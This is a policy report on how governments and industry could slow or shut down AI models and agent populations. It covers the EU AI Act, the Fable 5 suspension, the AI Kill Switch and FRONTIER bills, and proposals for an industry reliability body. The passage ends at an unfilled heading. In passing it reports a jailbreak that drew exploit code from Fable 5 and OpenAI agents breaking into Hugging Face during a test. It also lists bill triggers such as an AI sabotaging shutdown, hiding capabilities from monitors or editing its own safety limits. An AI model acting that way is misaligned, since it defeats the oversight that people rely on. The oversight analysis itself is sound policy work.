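The US government has kept its review of new models voluntary for now. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences or clearance. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill on 10 November to make reviews compulsory. Developers would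 have to give the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30 more. They would then generally have to adopt its recommendations before release, unless the government missed its deadline.

The reviews under Gottheimer's bill would check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would not flag a model for tending to drop a supplier after one bad news report.

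### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has given both jobs to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. Providers of these models have had duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

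The Commission can begin by requiring the provider to hand over documents and information by a deadline. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts. It can demand access to the model through the provider's normal interface or by other means, including access to the source code. The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office must evaluate the model and find serious and well-founded grounds for concern before the Commission can order the provider to reduce a risk.

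The Act calls these orders "requests", but a provider that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros, the maximum would be 1.5 billion euros.

The procedure has no overall deadline. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model, and at each stage it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A rule borrowed from product safety law gives a company at least 10 working days to put its case before an authority acts against it, but in an urgent case the Commission can act first and hear the company afterwards. The powers are only four months old, so there is little practice to go by. Under a related law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and issued the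 first fine in December 2025. Officials would presumably move much faster against a dangerous model, but weeks seem more realistic than hours if they have to evaluate it first.

The European law has a better idea of what can go wrong. It puts extra duties on providers whose models carry "systemic risk", and it presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The definition covers significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale through the firms that build on a model, even if nobody loses control of anything. A surge of 150,000 cancellations by agents that each follow instructions might fit. However, the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities of such models, and cancelling an order requires little capability.

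The Commission could perhaps use this definition long before any surge, by asking a provider to count similar actions across its accounts and slow them down once their number passes some threshold. This might be the best use of a slow procedure. It would be more like the German programme to change the settings on solar panels than a dispatcher's instruction.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, the US government showed how fast it could act under a different kind of law. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, to help them find software weaknesses before attackers did.

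Researchers at Amazon bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government's discovery of the researchers' report led to the directive.

On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received the directive. Citing national security authorities, it required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But the directive took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it removed access for everyone. Anthropic required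 30 days of customer data retention for Fable 5 to catch misuse, but records of what people typed don't establish their nationality.

The company announced the shutdown the same day but did not say what time it was complete. If the shutdown was complete by midnight, it took at most six hours and 39 minutes. Customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, the closest substitute, but they had to switch themselves, without notice, on a Friday evening.

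The directive's legal basis is less clear than its effect. Anthropic called it an export control and named no statute. Under long-standing American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. The directive's terms fit that pattern. However, those rules suit blueprints and source code better than a hosted model, whose users receive answers but not the model itself. WilmerHale raised a similar doubt about rented chips. Anthropic complied and settled the matter by negotiation, which left the legal question open. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced models.

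Anthropic objected the same day. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. It argued that such a finding should not be enough to recall a product from hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

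Anthropic's later tests support part of this. Eight other models, including some much weaker ones and one from a Chinese company, produced the same demonstration of an exploit, though Anthropic had strong reasons to want that result. It also says that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone consulted CAISI before the directive went out.

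The government had a case too. Officials had a report from a serious source about a model that shared its underlying system with a formidable hacking tool, and the model had been public for three days. Experts on both sides took about two weeks to find out whether the report mattered. If officials wait for that answer, someone may use the weakness in the meantime. An authority dealing with the purchasing agents would have the same problem and far less time to decide.

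The restart took much longer than the stop. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, starting with its own services. By then the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks each request. It blocked the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding work than before. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

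Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. It presented these as its own commitments, and some continued existing work, so it's hard to know how far the government insisted on them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

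In this episode, the government targeted some users but affected all of them, much as a grid operator who wants to stop car chargers has to black out whole streets. Grid emergency rules also define when an emergency ends, but here the two sides had to negotiate the end because nobody had specified in advance what would count as safe enough.

Anthropic is drafting such a measure for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores each technique on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These scores could make the next decision of this kind less arbitrary. A surge of cancelled orders would score zero on all four, because no one would have bypassed a safeguard.

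### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give the government roughly the statutory power Anthropic asked for. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement from Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes the bill as a way to slow, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

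The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the power to order AI shutdowns to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect government networks and essential services. The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar route, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

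Each company would have to keep the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- shut the system down

Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. These include slowing the model's responses, limiting access, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, and moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. On a power grid, most of these measures would be called curtailment, and the last would be called a reserve. The department would also have to consider the risk that a measure could itself disrupt essential services. Since it would only have to consider the graduated measures, a final rule might require no more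 than the four basic abilities.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
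- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions

The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry out the order on its own computers, so no official would have a shutdown button, as Anadolu stressed in its account of the bill. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could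 also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

The fine would be up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches. The higher figure is about thirteen times the maximum a power company faces per violation per day. For a firm that only just meets the revenue test, it equals about two weeks of income from the model. A provider that stood to lose $18,000 in fees by freezing its customers' agents would have no financial reason to defy the order.

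The bill fills a gap, because a provider under such an order could tell angry customers that it had no choice. But the bill does not expressly protect the provider from their claims for compensation. It also has no rule for ending an order. Unless a court or the Secretary cancels it, an order could continue after the danger has passed, and the Fable 5 case suggests that this omission matters in practice.

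A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That gives it time to investigate the incident but is far too long a wait if the incident still has to be contained. OpenAI took nine days to find evidence that its agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the 15 days would have started only then. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, also allows 15 days for most serious incidents but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

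It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this question and adds that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders, while one of the models was unreleased. Anadolu also wrote that the intrusion might not have activated the law.

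A lawyer for the government would answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left any such environment once they were inside another company's systems. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also more than an internal prototype. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers everything its agents did during the run. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion when a test affects anyone who has not agreed to take part.

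On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. According to Broadband Breakfast, he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. His chances may be better then, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Lau and colleagues report those wins but found little sign yet of what the new majorities will do about AI.

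### The Senate bill and the Super Intelligence Force

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed requiring a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the company, rather than the government, would decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the proposal, saying it would cause delay.

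Kennedy's attempt failed without a Senate vote on the merits of his bill. The day before the attempt, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators of both parties thought no AI legislation would advance. In October, Kennedy was still arguing that no government should hold the kill switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026).

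His proposal would add little to what providers can do already. Anthropic turned off two models in an evening and OpenAI replaced one in a day, though no law required them to be able to. A legal requirement might have helped OpenAI in July, when its staff missed a version of the model that was still running. But a provider would still have to decide alone whether to interrupt its own customers for the sake of a supplier it had never heard of.

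On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton knows how automatic halts work, having chaired the SEC when they stopped trading across the market in March 2020. The Force is tasked with coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

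Neither account gives the Force power to order a company to slow or stop a model, and a coordinating role does not normally include that power. The Force has been working from a voluntary accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, the companies are to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors, and they told the government they would do both by the end of 2026. They want the independent committee that will judge their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order puts no duties on private companies and has no penalties. The firm adds that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what courts and regulators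 expect of a careful company.

The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November to work with Clayton. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will pursue foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse or compromise American AI. Prosecutors can be very effective against people who intend harm, but none of the 1,500 deployers in the purchasing case intends any harm.

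Clayton could also gain a role in shutdown decisions through his other job, Director of National Intelligence. H.R. 9917 would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Director before issuing an emergency order. Trump would first have to sign the bill, and iDNES.cz reports that he doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI and opposes slowing its development.

Some House Republicans have started with the government's own agents. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the AI INSIGHT Act, under which CISA would help federal civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit what each agent can access, monitor it and shut it off if necessary. The plan is modest but has a good chance of working, because each agency owns its network and can set the rules for everything on it. It would not cover agents that work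 for private buyers.

### When every agent obeys its user

Lieu has said that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and his bill is clearly about agents. But its triggers describe a single system that has turned against the people in charge of it. In the purchasing case, by contrast, 150,000 agents each cancel an order because they have some reason to after a news report, and most of their deployers would approve.

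| Trigger in H.R. 9917 | Do the purchasing agents meet it? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a shutdown instruction | No, since nobody has given one |
| Unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage | Possibly, if the law adds the agents together |
| Concealment from a monitor or shutdown mechanism | No, each agent acts openly |
| Loss of control | No, each agent pursues its deployer's goal |

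The outcome depends on whether the trigger for unintended conduct counts each deployer's agents separately or all of them together. One deployer's agents make 100 cancellations worth $200,000, which is a five-hundredth of the $100 million threshold. All the agents that share the provider's model, on its own service and on the two clouds, cancel orders worth $270 million. The bill refers to the conduct of a "covered technology", and a model is one technology however many copies are running, so it is at least reasonable to read the bill as counting the agents together.

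The conduct must also be "unintended by a developer or operator". The provider didn't intend its model to take $270 million of business from one supplier in 20 minutes, but each deployer wanted an agent that would drop a doubtful supplier. The bill does not define an operator, and it's unclear whether one party's intention is enough to take the conduct outside the law. Homeland Security would stress that the provider didn't intend the result, while a company fighting the order would argue that each agent did what its deployer wanted.

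It is also unclear what counts as damage. A supplier that loses $270 million of orders still has the goods, so its actual loss is smaller. If it would have made a 30% profit on those orders, it has lost $81 million, which is below the threshold. Its competitors may also have gained much of the business. The Secretary would need a view within minutes on a question accountants could argue about for months.

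Even on the reading most generous to the government, timing is a serious obstacle. The agents on the provider's model cancel 112.5 orders a second, worth a total of $225,000, so their cancellations pass $100 million after about seven minutes and 24 seconds. Only then has an incident "occurred", and the Secretary could not lawfully issue an order before that, however obvious the surge. If the order went out at that moment and immediately stopped the model everywhere, the supplier would still have 65,000 orders cancelled, including 15,000 by agents on the open-weight model. It would lose $130 million of orders instead of $300 million.

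That result is unlikely, because it assumes that CISA is counting cancellations, which it has no means of doing, and that consulting two other officials takes no time. It also assumes that the order binds the cloud companies, but the bill covers a cloud company only if it earned at least $500 million from that model in the previous year. If neither company earned that much, their agents would keep running, and the loss would be about $187 million. If the provider took as long to shut down the model as Anthropic may have taken with Fable 5, the surge would end more than six hours before the shutdown was complete.

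The other legal powers are no better suited to this situation. An export-control directive depends on who is using a model, and these buyers could all be American. The European Commission could open a case and learn a lot from it, but even its ordinary hearing period, counting weekends, is about a thousand times as long as the surge.

Congress could extend the bill's trigger to agent populations. The trigger might cover cases in which many copies of a model act alike and together cause serious harm, whether or not anyone intended the individual actions. This would give officials much more power than the present bill, which lets them restrain a system that has escaped somebody's control. They could hold thousands of businesses to contracts that the businesses have a right to cancel, perhaps with a failing supplier. Some people who would accept letting the government shut down a runaway system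 would object to that.

One phrase in the bill could allow a narrower approach. Companies must be able to suspend a "use pattern" that the Secretary has identified as posing a risk of a covered incident. Homeland Security could describe such a pattern before any incident, for example cancellations against one supplier at more than 20 times the normal rate. A provider could then build a counter for that pattern and an automatic pause, similar to the price bands on stock exchanges. But the bill only requires companies to keep the ability ready. The Secretary's express power to order its use begins after an incident, so an automatic pause would need either the provider's consent or a further rule.

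If such a pause began at minute 2 and covered both the provider and the clouds, their agents would have cancelled 13,500 orders. Including cancellations by the open-weight agents, the total would have been 28,500 orders, worth $57 million. No official would have had to decide anything that day, but somebody would have had to choose the multiple of 20 beforehand, find the normal rates for chair suppliers and for hospitals, and revise the figures whenever a new model behaved differently. CISA's specialists know about computer security and CAISI's know about models, but neither group knows much about how companies buy chairs.

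## An industry reliability body under public supervision

A government that lacks expertise can get it from industry. Congress did this for the power grid and for stockbrokers by letting companies write binding rules for themselves, which a federal agency can reject. A body that writes such rules is called a self-regulatory organisation. By the summer of 2026, supporters of one for AI included the heads of some of the companies it would regulate.

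### How the grid's rules became binding

On 9 November 1965 a badly set relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded line, and within minutes about 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power. In 1968, partly to head off federal legislation, the utilities voluntarily formed the body that is now NERC and began to set joint standards, which no law required anyone to follow. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman) argues that the system worked well for decades, partly because each utility had a reason to watch its neighbours. One company's failure could black out a whole region and damage everyone's equipment.

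On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. The local utility's alarm software had failed without its operators noticing, and one of the main monitoring tools at the area's reliability coordinator was not working. About 50 million people lost power. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards, but NERC had no power to fine them.

Congress made the standards enforceable in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC gave NERC its statutory role the next year, and the first binding standards took effect in 2007. Industry experts draft a standard, the industry votes on it, and NERC's board adopts it. FERC then approves it or sends it back. NERC and six regional bodies audit companies and propose penalties, which FERC can review.

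### Proposals to copy NERC and FINRA

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, proposed the grid model for AI in a 2024 article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank. He thought American policy was placing duties on businesses that use AI but too few on those that develop it. He compared this to what happened after a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world that July. Delta, an airline that used the software, faced lawsuits over cancelled flights, while Covino expected CrowdStrike to avoid legal liability.

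Covino also thought an industry body had a better chance in Congress than a new regulator, since Republicans had sponsored a similar plan for the cybersecurity of water utilities. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. He acknowledged that critics would worry about capture and lax standards, and that the grid's system had taken decades to develop.

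The most detailed design copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) argued that a developer that spends more time on safety loses customers to one that doesn't. FINRA deals with the same problem among more than 3,000 brokerage firms by making membership compulsory, so they all bear the cost of the rules. In July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) described the design in more detail.

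Any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. Only a handful of models exceed this threshold, which is ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A government supervisor would update the threshold, because members would be tempted to set it to their own advantage.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A new governor would need majority support from both groups, and the supervisor could veto the choice. In April Thomas wanted a seat for every member company, but by July he preferred elected industry governors, which would make it harder for one company to shape the rules in its favor. The board matters a lot because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so the supervisor would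 follow current politics.

The supervisor would be a new agency inside the Commerce Department, built around the part of CAISI that tests models. Every rule would need its approval. It could also order the industry body to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. FERC, by contrast, can demand a standard from NERC but can't write one itself.

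A levy on compute providers would fund the body, and the providers would pass the cost on to their customers. Customers running foreign and open-weight models on American machines would therefore contribute too, and no single developer could gain much influence by threatening to withhold its share. The body would need the money to hire good AI engineers, whose pay Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year each.

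The body's staff would audit members' training, testing and monitoring. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if a company planned to use them only internally. The body itself would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests, and leave large fines and suspensions mostly to the supervisor. A company could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

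Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without getting a vote. Cloud hosts, resellers and deployers could offer a closed foreign model only if the industry body had certified it. The supervisor might keep a register of foreign open-weight models that had passed its tests, and a deployer would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. Thomas expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals. The register would at least cover purchasing agents on a deployer's own machines, which no cloud host can do, but it would control only which model they use, not how many orders they cancel.

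### Support from the companies and the Treasury

Thomas reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal AI rules in June 2026. Google's framework adopted the FINRA structure. OpenAI's identified CAISI as having the core expertise, and Anthropic's proposed financial tests to decide which companies the rules should cover.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with his own plan. A board of independent technical experts would review models, the industry would fund the body, and the body would work with government laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk praised the plan. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

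Claims Journal also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Companies had complained about improvised decisions such as the Fable 5 suspension, and banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would require, or how the SEC would oversee companies that are not yet publicly traded.

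The administration has so far settled for a weaker arrangement, the voluntary accord of 29 September. The body Hassabis proposed still does not exist, with a month left in the year.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main U.S. House bill on advanced AI, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write rules, rather than create an industry body to do so. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The Under Secretary would also license private verifiers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier, which would report on them at least every six months.

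Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, likes that verifiers would compete and could lose their licences, but wants the government to have more ways to put pressure on a company before a catastrophe is imminent.

The emergency power is more relevant to a balancing authority. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and could limit the order to certain users, purposes or means of access. In an urgent case, the Secretary could act before hearing from the company. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, a requirement the AI Kill Switch Act lacks.

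An order would also bind anyone who knew of it and took part with the developer in the restricted activity. That would probably include a cloud company serving the model under licence, however little the company earned from it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), federal officials could restrict a model on these grounds only through such an order. They could presumably no longer use an export-control directive to do so, as they may have done with Fable 5.

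The purchasing agents would not trigger any of this. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped someone's control. Cancelling an order for chairs is not one of these acts, and $300 million is below the $1 billion threshold.

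The bill's future is uncertain. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules after the Hugging Face intrusion. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing.

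According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan has since been rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build new models. It would also let states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

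### Standards without a control room

None of these plans would create a balancing authority. In the power grid, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators tell generators to produce more power or order local companies to cut off a neighbourhood, working from control rooms staffed day and night. NERC does not give these orders. It writes and enforces standards, certifies the operators in those rooms, and audits the companies that employ them.

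The 2003 blackout exposed problems with both setting reliability standards and operating the grid. Congress could fix the voluntary standards by passing a law to make them mandatory. But operators in Ohio also couldn't see their own lines failing because their alarms had stopped working, and a fine would not have restored the alarms in time.

Finance divides the work in a similar way. FINRA examines brokers, while exchanges pause trading in the shares they list. Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, so an industry body can have the power to halt activity. Most proposed AI bodies are modelled on FINRA rather than on an exchange.

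A control room needs live data, someone on duty to read it, and the power to give instructions. The AI proposals provide little of this.

| Arrangement | Live data | Operator on duty | Power to instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator on the grid | Yes | Yes, at all hours | Yes, binding on the companies in its area |
| NERC-like body proposed in CEPA | No | No | No, it would enforce standards |
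| Thomas's industry body and supervisor | No, audits and tests | No | Suspension, as a penalty for breaking rules |
| FRONTIER Act | No, incident reports within 72 hours | No | Yes, the Secretary of Commerce could order partial limits |

The Hassabis and Bessent plans, as Claims Journal describes them, are also about vetting models. Some proposals do include a way to pass on warnings. Thomas would have each developer appoint a safety officer, and these officers would form a committee that could take emerging risks straight to the board. Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would give the government the names of three people to contact. A contact list would have helped Hugging Face in July, but someone still has to recognize a problem before using it.

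Lau and colleagues report that a new House caucus on AI safety plans to serve as a rapid-response group for Congress, using its members' contacts to find out why a system malfunctioned and advising Congress on what to do. The caucus could help lawmakers respond to an incident but will have no power to stop one.

Cost is probably not the reason these plans lack a duty desk. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about six people, allowing for holidays and sickness. Four seats would take 24 people, and even at $1 million per person they would cost $24 million a year, less than 2% of FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. But the operators would need counts of what agents are doing across providers, clouds and marketplaces, which nobody yet collects, and a law obliging those companies to follow their instructions.

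Even without a control room, a standards body could write the rule that the AI Kill Switch Act lacks, requiring members to pause cancellations automatically when those against one supplier reach 20 times the normal rate. If the rule covered only the provider's own service and the pause began at minute 2, agents on all routes would still cancel 69,000 orders, worth $138 million. Letting members license their models only to clouds with the same pause would cut that total by more than half.

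Writing a good rule of this kind takes knowledge of purchasing, which a body of AI developers would mostly lack. On this point NERC may be a better model than FINRA, because electricity users have long been able to vote on its standards alongside power companies. An AI body could likewise give votes to deployers, marketplaces and suppliers.

### Capture and slow rules

Macey and colleagues argue that NERC now favours incumbents. Its standards suit large power stations that run constantly, and in their view these standards help justify market rules that work badly for renewable energy. They conclude that the government should oversee grid reliability more directly. Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, arguing that self-regulation has a narrow role there but cannot replace public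 oversight.

AI developers could shape a rule on surges to their own advantage in much the same way. They might set the trigger so high that the rule never interrupted a paying customer, or design the rule so that open-weight competitors couldn't comply. Thomas replies that independent governors would have a majority and that each developer would want its rivals inspected. He also thinks compliance costs would hardly keep newcomers out of a business that already requires billions of dollars of computing.

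These are reasonable answers for safety tests, where a careless company can gain an advantage over a careful one. They are less convincing for a pause that interrupts every company's customers equally, because no company would gain by pressing for it. AI providers also lack the utilities' old reason to watch each other, because a provider's own service keeps running when a rival's agents cancel a supplier's orders.

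NERC's slow standard-setting is a more serious problem. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused faults on power lines, and about 1,200 MW of solar power stopped almost at once because many inverters reacted in the same way. NERC sent the industry an alert within a year, but FERC approved the latest standards on modelling such equipment only in February 2026, more than nine years after the fire. AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

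FINRA can change its rules faster. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them, while a full rewrite often takes a few months. Thomas wants both procedures for AI. The body could use the longer one to require a pause, then adjust the multiple of 20 as a minor change whenever a new model behaved differently. This would work only if the supervisor agreed that such changes were minor, and a company whose customers kept hitting the limit would probably argue that they were not.

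### Whether FINRA can be copied

An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress can't simply copy FINRA. In the 1930s the SEC meant to let the exchanges lead and to hold its own powers in reserve. After failures in self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, and the agency now reviews a broad range of rules and disciplinary decisions.

The Constitution also requires real government supervision of any private body to which Congress gives coercive power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business. More supervision makes a private regulator easier to defend in court but brings back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

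The Cato essay therefore proposes several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. A cybersecurity body might answer to CISA, and a body for biological risks might answer to the health department. The bodies would set standards and run tests. Either the government would decide whether to block a model, or a body's decision to block one would take effect only after a quick official review.

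The power grid suggests that the constitutional objection would not rule out a body that had to act within minutes. PJM is a private company, and as a reliability coordinator it gives other companies binding instructions under standards that FERC has approved. Exchanges likewise halt trading under rules that the SEC approved in advance. A 15-minute pause is also much easier to justify than expelling a firm from its industry. A private body that froze agents on its own judgement, without an approved rule, would be in a far weaker position.

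But splitting the work by field would be awkward for agent populations, because a single model can buy chairs, write code and answer customers, and no federal agency supervises chair purchases.

### Antitrust limits on a joint slowdown

Without such a body, three model providers that saw the surge might agree by telephone to slow their customers' agents for an hour. American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output as one of the most serious violations, and a deployer that lost money could sue for three times its damages. Arguing that they were preventing harm may not help the providers, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

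The legal risk comes when rival providers share information and decide together what to do, which is roughly what a joint control room would be for. A provider that slows its own service under its own policy, or that obeys a government order, has made no agreement with anyone.

FINRA can coordinate standards among competitors because Congress authorized it by law. Thomas proposes that Congress make a similar exception for AI developers to coordinate on safety. Until Congress acts, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers that would be exempt from antitrust law. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains no such exemption.

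A broad exemption would be risky because companies that may lawfully discuss how much work to turn away could easily start discussing prices. A narrower exemption could cover only a published trigger and the counts needed to apply it. Each provider's system would then pause when the shared count reached the trigger, so the companies would have no reason to call each other during the surge.

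## The case against any central authority

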